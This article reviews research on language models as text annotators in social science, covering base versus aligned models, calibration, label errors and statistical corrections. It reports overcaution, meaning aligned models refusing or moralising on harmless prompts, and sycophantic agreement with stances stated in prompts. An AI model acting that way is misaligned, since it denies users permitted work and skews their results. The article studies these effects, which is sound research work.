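Lyman and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of six open models: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They tested "silicon sampling", in which a model answers as if it were a particular survey respondent.

In the first study, each prompt gave the model an identity and an attitude towards a group, such as being a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, then asked for an opinion of that group. The 450 combinations covered gender, race, religion, sexuality, party and, as a control, favourite colour. GPT-4o coded the replies.

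The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the aligned models up to ten times as often. When both received the same unfinished sentence, about 1% of the base replies moralised, compared with about 40% of the aligned replies. Telling the aligned models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant reduced such commentary, but refusals became more common. Even with that instruction, the content differed:

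| Reply | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the attitude in the prompt | almost 80% | about 60% |
| Negative about the group | about 33% | about 9% |

A third of the prompts stated a dislike, so about a third of faithful replies would be negative. The base and aligned models differed most on these prompts. When the prompt stated a neutral attitude, the aligned models were slightly more consistent with it than the base models were.

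For political parties, the aligned and unaligned models hardly differed in how often they gave an opinion or stayed consistent with the prompt. Some of the largest gaps were for favourite colours, where the aligned models often gave no opinion about people who like orange or purple. Political caution therefore doesn't explain the gaps well.

The second study's human benchmark was an earlier survey in which 1,322 Americans each gave four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Lyman and colleagues gave the models each respondent's age, gender, ideology, party and socio-economic status, and asked for the same two lists. Refusals fell to under 0.1% for both base and aligned models. Most aligned models stopped after four words, while most base models kept writing. Both versions of the smaller Gemma usually gave only one word, so the researchers excluded them.

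The aligned models chose more positive and less extreme words than the base models. They overcorrected on tone, ending up more positive than the human answers. They were also further than the base models from the human answers in extremity, but closer in how often they mentioned social groups. The human respondents and the base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats. The aligned models greatly reduced that difference, which makes them look fairer but less representative of the public.

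The results on refusals, lectures and output format probably carry over to labelling, since all three affect whether a script can find a label in the model's reply. Lyman and colleagues expect similar patterns in annotation, though they didn't test this. The results on negativity carry over less easily, because an aligned model that won't voice dislike of a group may still recognise dislike in someone else's post. The study itself used an aligned model, GPT-4o, to judge which replies were negative or harmful. On a scale of agreement from 0 (chance) to 1, three human coders scored 0.75 among themselves and 0.73 with GPT-4o included.

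### Labels before and after tuning

The most direct labelling test is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), from IBM. The test used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to label whether replies written by AI systems were harmful. The table gives the results on BeaverTails, a human-labelled dataset. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random harmful reply as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

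| Model | AUC | False benign rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.52 | 9% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.81 | 35% | 82% |
| Granite 3.3 8B, base | 0.78 | 45% | 76% |
| Granite 3.3 8B, tuned | 0.88 | 29% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.56 | 6% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.81 | 77% | 94% |

The base versions of Llama and Mistral missed few harmful replies because they flagged nearly everything. Based on the published scores, Llama's false alarm rate fell from more than 75% before tuning to about 20% after. The tuned versions also had a higher AUC than the base versions on two other collections of harmful and harmless replies. Results were mixed on a fourth collection, which tested how well the models recognised refusals.

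Mistral's results show how both views could be partly right. After tuning, it was much better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, as the rival view predicts. But it also answered "yes" so rarely that it missed more than three quarters of the harmful replies. A researcher with access to the label probabilities could correct much of this by lowering the probability threshold for flagging a reply.

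The comparison has two weaknesses. Azmat and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each kind of model, and the prompts for the tuned versions explained the task at greater length. The texts also resemble the material that developers use for safety training, so the improvement may be smaller for social media posts.

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for stance. *Language Models Learn Metadata* (2024) tested the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has no instruction tuning, on parliamentary speeches for and against motions. The model's accuracy was close to chance, at 49% without examples and 51% with five. The study didn't test the tuned version, so it doesn't show how much tuning would have helped.

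Törnberg's results left open whether the bias against African-American English came before tuning. *Aligning to What?* (2025) suggests that much of it did. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Mistral base models on several sets of human preferences, including one about safety, and measured how a speaker's dialect affected the jobs the models associated with that speaker. The two base models started with very different biases, and the training barely changed either model's bias. This was much less training than a commercial model receives, and the task wasn't toxicity labelling.

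A full alignment process can have larger effects, and not always in the intended direction. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. Alignment reduced explicit racial bias from 49.6% of responses to 8.1%. But biased responses rose from 64.1% to 91.4% in word-association tasks that used "black" and "white" without making clear that the words referred to race. When the prompts used racially distinctive names instead, the rate for aligned models was 38.5%. As with Törnberg's models, the training seems to have worked best where the cue to race was easy to recognise.

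### What happens to confidence

Many researchers plan to use a model's confidence to decide which labels a person should check. This only works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

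ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N the total. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

Base models are often well calibrated because their training rewards accurate probabilities for the next word. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) had models predict how individuals would answer World Values Survey questions. Calibration error was higher in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, rising from 0.015 to 0.223 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.020 to 0.191 for Qwen3 14B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose only from 0.012 to 0.024, and on the other four datasets the tuned Llama was better calibrated than the base. The damage therefore depends on how the developer tuned the model. It also depends on how researchers measure confidence, though *Does Alignment Tuning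 Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) found consistent harm under stricter conditions.

Safety tuning is probably not the main reason models become less well calibrated after alignment. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the decline and that RLHF added little. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes more of the decline to preference training, but for reasons unrelated to safety. In that study, ordinary training on correct answers left a Qwen model well calibrated, while DPO on the same data made it less so. For the classification tasks, each DPO pair was a correct label and a random wrong one.

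*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through each stage of training. Confident wrong answers became up to 13.7 times as common as in the base model, and were most common after a stage that rewards answers a program can check. So a researcher who finds an aligned model overconfident can't conclude that guardrails caused the overconfidence.

Further training can improve an aligned model's calibration, so researchers don't need to go back to a base model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used it to reduce calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%.

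### Base models as annotators

A base model has no refusal training and usually gives better-calibrated probabilities. It can also be better at learning an unfamiliar standard from examples. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples of a task, many of them one person's judgements, and had them predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On general ability tests, where each question has one right answer, it helped more often than it hurt. These results suggest that a base model might adapt more readily to a codebook with an unusual definition of "toxic", if the researcher supplies examples.

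Base models also seem less likely to follow a hint in the prompt. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that, in all four open training pipelines it examined, post-training made models agree more with a stance stated in the prompt. A careless phrase that suggests the expected label may therefore sway an aligned model more than a base model. But this may be partly because base models respond less to instructions in general, including the codebook.

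Base models' main weakness as annotators is that they often give invalid answers. Without examples, the base models that Sorensen and colleagues tested put only about half of their probability on valid answers. Researchers can deal with this by giving the model several labelled posts in a fixed format, followed by the new post and the word "Label:". They then read the probabilities of the permitted labels instead of letting the model write. For example, if the probabilities are 0.30 for "repeal", 0.15 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "keep", the other 0.50 is spread over words that aren't labels. Dividing each label's probability by the labels' total of 0.50 gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

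Reading label probabilities guarantees a label for every post, but the labels may be inaccurate. When Ibrahim and Zaki used this method on a very small Qwen base model without examples, its macro-F1 on stance was 16.7 out of 100. With three equally common labels, a model that gave every post the same label would get that score. Adding examples doesn't always help. Azmat and colleagues tested three base models on three collections of harmful and harmless replies, and adding four examples raised the AUC in only four of the nine cases. The prompts with examples also used different label words, which may have affected the results.

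Researchers can use the same method with an open aligned model, provided they read the probabilities before the model writes out its reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that after doing so, a model almost always gave its final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer was right.

Better probabilities also don't remove a model's bias against certain wording. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, read label probabilities from five open instruction-tuned models and set each cut-off so that the model flagged as many news comments as human raters did. Every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you", at least three times as often as harmless comments with none.

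A third option is to train a base model for labelling instead of conversation. Additional training to give calibrated answers raised the small Qwen model's stance score from 16.7 to 48.2, although it didn't help on every task. Sorensen and colleagues propose "spectrum tuning", which trains a base model on many tasks in which people's answers vary. It raised the total probability assigned to valid answers to more than 90% and usually kept or improved the base model's calibration.

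For most projects, a base model is more useful as a check than as a replacement. A researcher can label a few hundred posts with both versions of an open model, using the same examples in the prompt, and have people read the posts that the two versions label differently. If the aligned version labels posts "neutral" that the base version and the human readers assign to a side, caution from safety tuning is a plausible cause. If the base version's labels are close to random, the comparison won't help much. Researchers who label with GPT or Claude have no base version to check against.

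Some base models have also picked up the effects of tuning from other models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models were almost never swayed by misleading cues that swayed their aligned versions. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. Comparing its base and aligned versions could therefore underestimate the effect of tuning.

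### How to isolate safety tuning

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) came close to the ideal test, in which models differ only in their safety data. It trained Llama models on the same instructions with different amounts of safety data, such as none, 500 examples or 2,000. The added examples made the replies safer with little loss of quality, but too many made the models treat harmless requests as dangerous. The study measured replies to users, so it does not show how the same models would have labelled posts.

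A version of this experiment for annotation could use four models:

| Model | Instruction data | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Identical | None |
| Padded | Identical | 2,000 ordinary examples |
| Light safety | Identical | 500 safety examples and 1,500 ordinary ones |
| Full safety | Identical | 2,000 safety examples |

The padded model shows whether extra training of any kind changes the labels. The researchers would have to remove refusals and evasive answers from the shared instruction data, because these can pass on another model's caution, as may have happened with Zephyr. They could then repeat the comparison for preference training, giving only some of the versions pairs that favour the more cautious reply. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) shows that such work is practical. The study took open base models through supervised training, DPO and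 reinforcement learning, and varied the mix of value-related data at each stage.

All four models could follow instructions, so the researchers could give them the same codebook and prompt. They would score the models' labels against the same gold labels for stance, hate speech and matched pairs of dialects, and count refusals separately. If safety tuning causes neutrality bias, the share of neutral labels should rise from the padded model to the light one and again to the full one, especially on ambiguous posts. If safety tuning helps a model recognise harm, the false benign rate for implicit hate should fall, which could happen even as the share of neutral labels rises.

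The test set would need to be fairly large. If two versions disagree on a share d of n posts, the 95% margin of error for the difference in how often they use a label is at most about:

1.96 × √(d / n)

If the two versions disagreed on 10% of posts, the margin of error would be 3.7 percentage points with the 280 abortion tweets in Kotte's test and 1.4 points with 2,000 tweets. The researchers should also train each version several times, since two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

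A cheaper first step would be to use existing models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) lists published checkpoints from several model families, including the Llama 3.1 8B base that Tam studied, Meta's Instruct version of it, and three stages of Tülu 3 built on the same base. Labelling one set of posts with all five would show at which stage the labels change and whether the two developers' training changes them in the same way. It wouldn't separate the effect of safety data from the effects of the rest of each stage. An effect found in an 8-billion-parameter model might also be larger or smaller in the closed models that many social scientists use, and only the companies that own those models could run the full experiment on them.

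## How label errors change research findings

Researchers usually publish a percentage, a gap between two groups or a trend over time rather than individual labels. The same number of wrong labels can leave one of these results unchanged but badly distort another, depending on which texts the model gets wrong. A researcher who knows the false benign rate (FBR) and the false alarm rate (FAR) can calculate most of these effects.

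### From error rates to a percentage

Suppose a share p of the posts in a collection is truly hateful. The model's count of hateful posts has two parts, the hateful posts it catches and the harmless posts it wrongly flags:

estimated prevalence = p(1 − FBR) + (1 − p)FAR

With p = 0.43 and the error rates from the hate-speech test by Kotte, the formula reproduces each model's estimate.

| Model | FBR | FAR | Caught, share of all tweets | Wrongly flagged, share of all tweets | Estimated prevalence |
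|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 | 29.4% | 13.6% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 | 40.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 0.065 | 0.533 | 40.2% | 30.4% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's overall percentage matches the true one exactly, although 136 of its 500 labels are wrong, about 68 of each kind. The two kinds of error cancel out only when p, the share of tweets that are hateful, equals FAR / (FBR + FAR), which is 43% for Zephyr. If its error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would report 28% in a collection where 10% of tweets were hateful, and 55% in one where 70% were. Test sets often contain far more hateful posts than ordinary social media does, so a researcher who checked only the overall percentage could approve Zephyr and then report nearly three times as much hate speech as the real data contains.

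### When both groups have the same error rates

Many studies compare groups instead of reporting one percentage. If the model has the same error rates in both groups, the false alarms partly cancel when the researcher subtracts one estimate from the other, which leaves:

estimated difference = true difference × (1 − FBR − FAR)

For Mistral, the factor is 1 − 0.051 − 0.604 = 0.345, so about two thirds of any true difference disappears. If 20% of posts are hateful in one online community and 40% in another, Mistral's labels would put the rates at 67.3% and 74.2%. The labels would show a rate only about a tenth higher in the second community, when the true rate is twice as high.

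Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It leaves the direction of the difference correct as long as FBR and FAR add up to less than 1, but it makes the difference harder to detect. By the usual formula, a researcher would need about 80 posts from each community for an 80% chance of detecting the true gap at the 5% significance level, but about 680 with Mistral's labels. Machine labelling is cheap, so collecting more posts can often make up for this loss.

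Even random label errors can make an effect look too large in a regression with several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression (the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes). Researchers who expect attenuation may miss this and treat label errors as harmless, assuming that if they find an effect despite the errors, the true effect is even larger. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) calls this assumption a widespread misconception. It does hold for an ordinary least-squares regression with one explanatory variable, if the errors are unrelated to anything else in the study.

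### When error rates differ between groups

Differential error, where the error rate varies between the groups being compared, can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 20% of posts are toxic in each of two communities, and the model misses 10% of the toxic posts in both. It wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in the first community and 30% in the second, perhaps because the second uses a dialect that the model tends to label as hostile. The model would then label 26% of posts as toxic in the first community and 42% in the second.

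- First community: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%
- Second community: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 42%

The labels show a gap of 16 percentage points between two equally toxic communities. Collecting more posts makes this worse, since the false gap stays the same size while its margin of error shrinks. Error rates that differ between communities can also reverse a real difference. If 30% of the first community's posts were toxic, the model would label 34% as toxic, and the less toxic community would still appear more toxic, at 42%.

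Label errors can change a study's findings even when the annotator is highly accurate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older one. An annotator read 10,000 patients' notes and recorded whether each mentioned a side effect. The new drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
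|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the most accurate estimate of the new drug's safety. The other two annotators were almost as accurate as each other, but one's labels made the drug look much safer than it was and the other's made it look more dangerous.

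The same problem appears in real data. TeBlunthuis and colleagues took 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated for toxicity and compared those ratings with labels from Google's Perspective API. Perspective matched the human labels 92% of the time, but it was somewhat more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. They then used each set of labels to test whether toxicity was related to the number of likes a comment received, accounting for identity disclosure. Using Perspective's labels, they found a small negative effect of likes, but using the human labels, they detected no relationship.

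The correlation between Perspective's errors and identity disclosure was only 0.12, which shows that even a small differential error can create a false finding in a large dataset. Perspective isn't a safety-tuned chatbot, so differential error can occur without safety tuning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues and surrounding context also shift language models' labels. A reaction to prestige would be enough to distort a study comparing famous companies with obscure ones.

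Overall scores can hide differential error when it affects a small topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined classifiers for hate speech in TikTok comments about immigration. Comments on border control made up about 1% of the test set, but classifiers trained on language-model labels concentrated false alarms there at four to five times the expected rate, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Leaving out the topic changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, too little for anyone to notice the problem from that score. The topic had only about 11 test comments, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but such errors could mislead a researcher studying border control.

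Error rates don't always differ between groups, though. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared model labels with the judgements of individual people from different demographic groups. On two of three datasets, the model's error rate didn't differ across the groups. On the third, the model's labels differed from Black evaluators' judgements 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. The study grouped the people who judged the texts, so it doesn't show whether the labels are equally accurate for different groups of authors. It does suggest that researchers should check whether error rates differ in their own data before assuming that they do.

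### Neutral labels and measures of polarisation

Neutrality bias affects measures of polarisation most directly, because these depend on how far apart people's positions are. Suppose 70% of posts from Republican accounts support repealing Section 230, 10% support keeping it and 20% are neutral, and that the percentages for repealing and keeping it are reversed for Democratic accounts. A researcher might score repeal posts as +1, neutral posts as 0 and keep posts as −1, then measure polarisation as the gap between the two parties' averages.

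| | True labels | 40% of posts on both sides labelled neutral | 40% of repeal posts and 10% of keep posts labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican average | +0.60 | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| Democratic average | −0.60 | −0.36 | −0.57 |
| Gap between parties | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Average of both parties | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

If the model wrongly labels posts on both sides as neutral at the same rate, polarisation looks 40% lower than it is. Among Republican posts labelled as taking a side, those favouring repeal still outnumber those opposing it by seven to one, so a researcher who needs only that ratio could still use the labels. If the model wrongly labels pro-repeal posts as neutral more often than posts supporting the law, the public also appears to lean towards keeping the law, when it is actually evenly split.

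Neutrality bias can also create a false trend. As the worked example of preference training suggested, the bias probably affects mainly ambiguous posts. Suppose 80% of posts take a side every year, but people write more bluntly over time, and the blunt share of these posts rises from 50% to 80%. If the model labels 5% of the blunt posts and 50% of the ambiguous ones as neutral, the share of all posts that appear to take a side rises from 58% to 69%. The researcher would report that more people were taking sides, although only their writing style had changed.

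Models can overuse neutral labels for reasons other than political caution, and the effect on a published percentage is the same whatever the cause. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared model and human labels on Bengali social media posts and counted how often models chose "No", "Neutral" or "Other" when people had chosen a more specific label. On average, the models missed about 37 of 46 hateful posts, 26 of 35 sarcastic ones, and 85 of 184 posts with a positive or negative tone. They also missed 57% of the posts that people had assigned to specialised topics such as sport, technology and the economy. Safety training is unlikely to make a model avoid the label "sport", so some of these errors probably come from a general tendency to choose the default category or from a weaker grasp of Bengali.

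### Changing the model during a study

A project that runs for several years may outlast the model it started with. If the researcher then switches models, the change in error rates becomes part of the measured trend. Suppose hate speech on a platform falls from 43% of posts to 20%, and the researcher labels the first period with Zephyr and the second with Mistral. With the error rates from Kotte's test, the estimates would be 43.0% and 67.3%, so the published chart would show hate speech rising by more than half when it actually fell. Kotte warns that switching models mid-project could reverse a conclusion in this way, even if the researcher never changes the analysis.

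Switching to a new version of the same model can have a similar effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini judge the same scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and by 53 points between the Gemini versions. Running a version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so random variation can't explain the drop. Judging a paper's quality differs from labelling a post, but a researcher who used these verdicts to track the quality of submissions would have mistaken the change of model version for a large drop in quality.

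Researchers can't remove such shifts with a standard adjustment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the size and direction of the change differed between proposals and code reviews. Switching to a different model family was at least as disruptive as switching to a new version.

A model that runs on a company's servers can change its behaviour while keeping the same name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers collected in June and August under one model name. One component of the model's bias had halved, while another was unchanged. The model also reasoned before answering 59% of the time in June and every time in the later configuration. A single overall score could have hidden the change in bias.

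A researcher who downloads a model and keeps its weights and settings fixed avoids shifts in error rates caused by model updates. Someone who depends on an API can relabel the earlier posts with the newer model, so that the same model labels the whole period. Relabeling doesn't correct the model's errors, and the measured trend will still be wrong if the language of the posts has changed in a way that affects the error rates.

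### Relabelling two published studies

Yang and Wang also tested how much the choice of model changes research results. They took two published studies that had relied on human labels, relabelled the texts with eight downloadable models, and repeated the original analysis with each model's labels.

The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Trained raters had scored the children's essays, and the programme improved argumentative writing in social studies by 0.44 on the study's effect-size scale. The improvement was also significant when each of the eight models scored the essays, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. The larger estimate is 84% higher than the smaller one, which could affect whether a school thinks the programme is worth its cost.

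Agreement with the human raters didn't reliably show which model would give the best estimate. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, at 0.73, but produced a rather modest estimate of the effect. Gemma's scores had a lower correlation, 0.65, but produced the estimate closest to the original.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits Russian officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. Using labels from crowd-workers, the original researchers found that it did, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some of the models reproduced this result. Labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced the opposite result, that the broadcasts were more likely to blame officials for bad news than to credit them with good news. Gemma and Gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, labeled half of the news items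 differently.

The human labels in both studies may be wrong too, particularly for something as subtle as implied credit in a news report. But two contradictory conclusions can't both be true, so at least some of the models were badly wrong. Safety tuning probably doesn't explain the different essay scores, since children's writing about social studies rarely contains anything harmful. It could have played some part in the Russian case, where a model had to decide whether a report credited or blamed politicians, but Yang and Wang didn't test for it.

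### How often the conclusion changes

Two studies can't show how common such reversals are. Yang and Wang cite research on "LLM hacking", wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or through deliberate manipulation. The LLM hacking researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

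Each hypothesis compared how often a label appeared in two groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative Party manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers ran the same logistic regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether both gave the same answer at the 5% significance level. They distinguished four types of error:

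| Error | What the model's labels do | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Show a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | Miss a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Type S (sign) | Show a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M (magnitude) | Get the direction right but the size wrong | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

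The headline risk combines the first three types of error. With GPT-4o, the conclusion was wrong for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and for 36% of those where they showed one. The average of these two rates is 31%, the lowest of any model, compared with 50% for the smallest Llama model. Only 2.7% of the significant effects that GPT-4o correctly identified had estimates within 10% of the true size.

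Differential error probably contributed to the Type I errors. When the researchers replaced the model's labels with random ones, they found false differences 8% of the time, because random labels have no connection to the groups. The models' labels produced false differences more than three times as often, which suggests that the models' errors were often related to the groups being compared.

However, some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the researchers count a Type I error, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. They found that when the conclusions differed, the two estimates were significantly different from each other in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. The other 34% to 42% could be small changes that happened to cross the significance threshold.

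A p-value close to the 0.05 threshold was one of the clearest warning signs of an error. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the risk of a Type I error approached 70%. Errors still occurred when p-values were far from the threshold, so a very low p-value from machine labels doesn't guarantee that the finding is real.

The risk also varied by task. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour and 52% for coding location in a set of essays. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The risk was 50% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 37% for the 8-billion one and 32% for the 70-billion one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so those available now may do better.

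More accurate labels generally meant a lower risk of a wrong conclusion, but accuracy was a weak predictor. A statistical model of the risk explained only 15% of the variation, and label accuracy accounted for about 8% of that. Whether prompts were brief or detailed, or included examples, made almost no difference once accuracy was taken into account. Strong agreement among the human annotators didn't predict a lower risk, so a researcher can't assume that a task is safe to automate because people find it easy.

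Deliberately producing a false finding was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for 70%. Trying dozens of analyses will produce some false positives in any field, but with language models each attempt costs very little, and readers see only the one that the researcher reports.

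The true risk in ordinary research could be higher than these figures, because the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, including many of the hardest cases. It could also be lower, because the researchers generated about half of the hypotheses automatically, for example by comparing texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't. A social scientist might choose comparisons with larger differences, which are less likely to produce an error.

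The study measures the combined effect of all sources of labelling error, including vague categories, weak models and poorly worded prompts, so it doesn't show how much comes from safety tuning. All 18 models were instruction-tuned, with no base models for comparison. Sensitive tasks also don't stand out as the riskiest. GPT-4o's risk was 26% for explicit hate speech, 34% for implicit hate speech and 25% for the stance of tweets in the data from Gilardi and colleagues, compared with 52% for the location task. These tasks differ in difficulty and in the hypotheses tested, so safety tuning could still cause some of the errors on hate speech and stance.

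## Correcting results with human labels and confidence scores

A researcher can correct a percentage calculated from a model's labels without knowing why the labels are wrong. Safety tuning, a vague codebook and a poor grasp of slang may have shifted them. If people label a random sample of the same posts, the gap between their labels and the model's reflects all of these causes, and the researcher can subtract it from the model's percentage. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out this approach for economists in *Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a black box so that their advice will still hold when developers change how they train models.

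The correction improves the overall result but doesn't change the individual labels, so someone who wants to find and read the hateful posts still has to deal with the model's original mistakes.

### Working backwards from the error rates

The simplest correction rearranges the prevalence formula. If q is the share of posts that the model labels hateful, then:

true prevalence = (q − FAR) / (1 − FBR − FAR)

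For Mistral in Kotte's hate-speech test, this gives (0.752 − 0.604) / 0.345 = 0.43, the same share as in the gold labels. The two shares have to match because the error rates come from the same tweets.

In a new collection, the formula works only if the model makes mistakes at the same rates as before. Suppose 43% of the new posts are hateful, but Mistral's false alarm rate is 55% instead of 60.4%. Mistral would flag 72.2% of the posts, and the formula with the old rates would give a prevalence of 34%. If only 5% of the new posts were hateful and the false alarm rate were still 55%, the formula would give −10%. The errors are this large because the formula divides by 0.345, which almost triples any mistake in the numerator.

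The formula also makes poor use of a small sample. If people label 200 random posts, about 86 will be hateful and 114 harmless, so the researcher has to estimate each error rate from only part of the sample. For Mistral, the 95% margin of error is then about 16 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the model and counted the hateful posts among the 200 would have a margin of 6.9 points. The formula makes most sense when the error rates come from a large earlier study and the researcher has good reason to think they still apply.

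### Measuring the gap directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the researcher to know the error rates. Count each hateful label as 1 and each harmless label as 0. For a percentage, the method is:

corrected share = model's share in the whole collection + average of (human label − model label) in the random sample

The gap for a single post is −1 if the model wrongly labeled it hateful, +1 if the model missed a hateful post, and 0 if the model's label matched the human label.

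Suppose Mistral labels several million posts with the same prevalence of hate and the same error rates as Kotte's tweets, and flags 75.2% of them as hateful. People then label a random sample of 200. A typical sample would contain about 69 false alarms and 4 missed hateful posts, so the hateful share would be about 32.2 points lower by the human labels than by Mistral's. Subtracting this gap from 75.2% gives a corrected share of 43.0%.

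The 95% margin of error depends on how much the gap varies from post to post:

1.96 × √(variance of the gap / number of human labels) = 1.96 × √(0.262 / 200) = 7.1 points

This leaves out the uncertainty in the model's share, which is negligible for millions of posts. The 200 human labels alone would give the same 43.0% on average, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 200) = 6.9 points. The correction has removed Mistral's bias, but Mistral's labels are too inaccurate to add any precision.

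A better annotator can make the margin of error much narrower. The table gives the margins for the same 200 human labels and a true prevalence of 43%.

| Labels used | FBR | FAR | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | – | 6.9 points |
| Human labels and Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 7.1 points |
| Human labels and Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 7.2 points |
| Human labels and an invented, more accurate model | 5% | 5% | 3.1 points |

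Zephyr also adds no information to the human labels, although its uncorrected estimate happened to be exactly right. The invented model makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 980 human labels alone.

A refinement of the method is to multiply the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the margin of error. For Mistral, the best weight is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 6.3 points. Human labels alone would give the same precision with 237 posts, so Mistral's millions of labels improve precision as much as having a person label about 37 more posts.

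The main assumption is that the human-labelled posts are a random sample of the collection. If the annotators skip posts they find difficult, or the researcher keeps only the posts the annotators agreed on, the average gap no longer describes the whole collection. The researcher also has to use the same model and prompt for the sample and the collection.

### Choosing which posts people read

Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, lets the researcher send some kinds of post to human annotators more often than others. It gives every post a corrected label:

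corrected label = model label + (R / π) × (human label − model label)

Here R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that post for human labelling. Suppose the model labels a post hateful (1), the researcher had a 2% chance of choosing it, and a person labels it harmless (0). Its corrected label is 1 + (1 / 0.02) × (0 − 1) = −49. That number is meaningless for a single post. But the post represents about 50 similar ones, most of which nobody read, so the average over the collection is correct. The researcher can also use the corrected labels as the outcome in a regression. In the full method, a statistical model first learns to predict the human labels from the language model's labels and other information, which makes the estimate more precise.

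The researcher must know π, the probability that a post is selected for human annotation, for every post, and it can't be zero for any of them. The method assumes nothing about the model's errors, so it also works when the model refuses to label a post. The researcher can enter every refused post as "harmless", and the correction will remove the error this causes, provided that human annotators label some of the refused posts.

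Unequal sampling helps measure rare categories, but the estimates can still be imprecise. Suppose a model flags 2,000 posts in a collection of 100,000. People read 200 of the flagged posts and find that 120 are hateful, then read 200 of the other 98,000 and find 2 more. The corrected total is 1,200 + 980 = 2,180 hateful posts, or 2.2% of the collection. The margin of error is roughly 1.4 percentage points, because almost half of the estimate comes from two posts that each represent 490.

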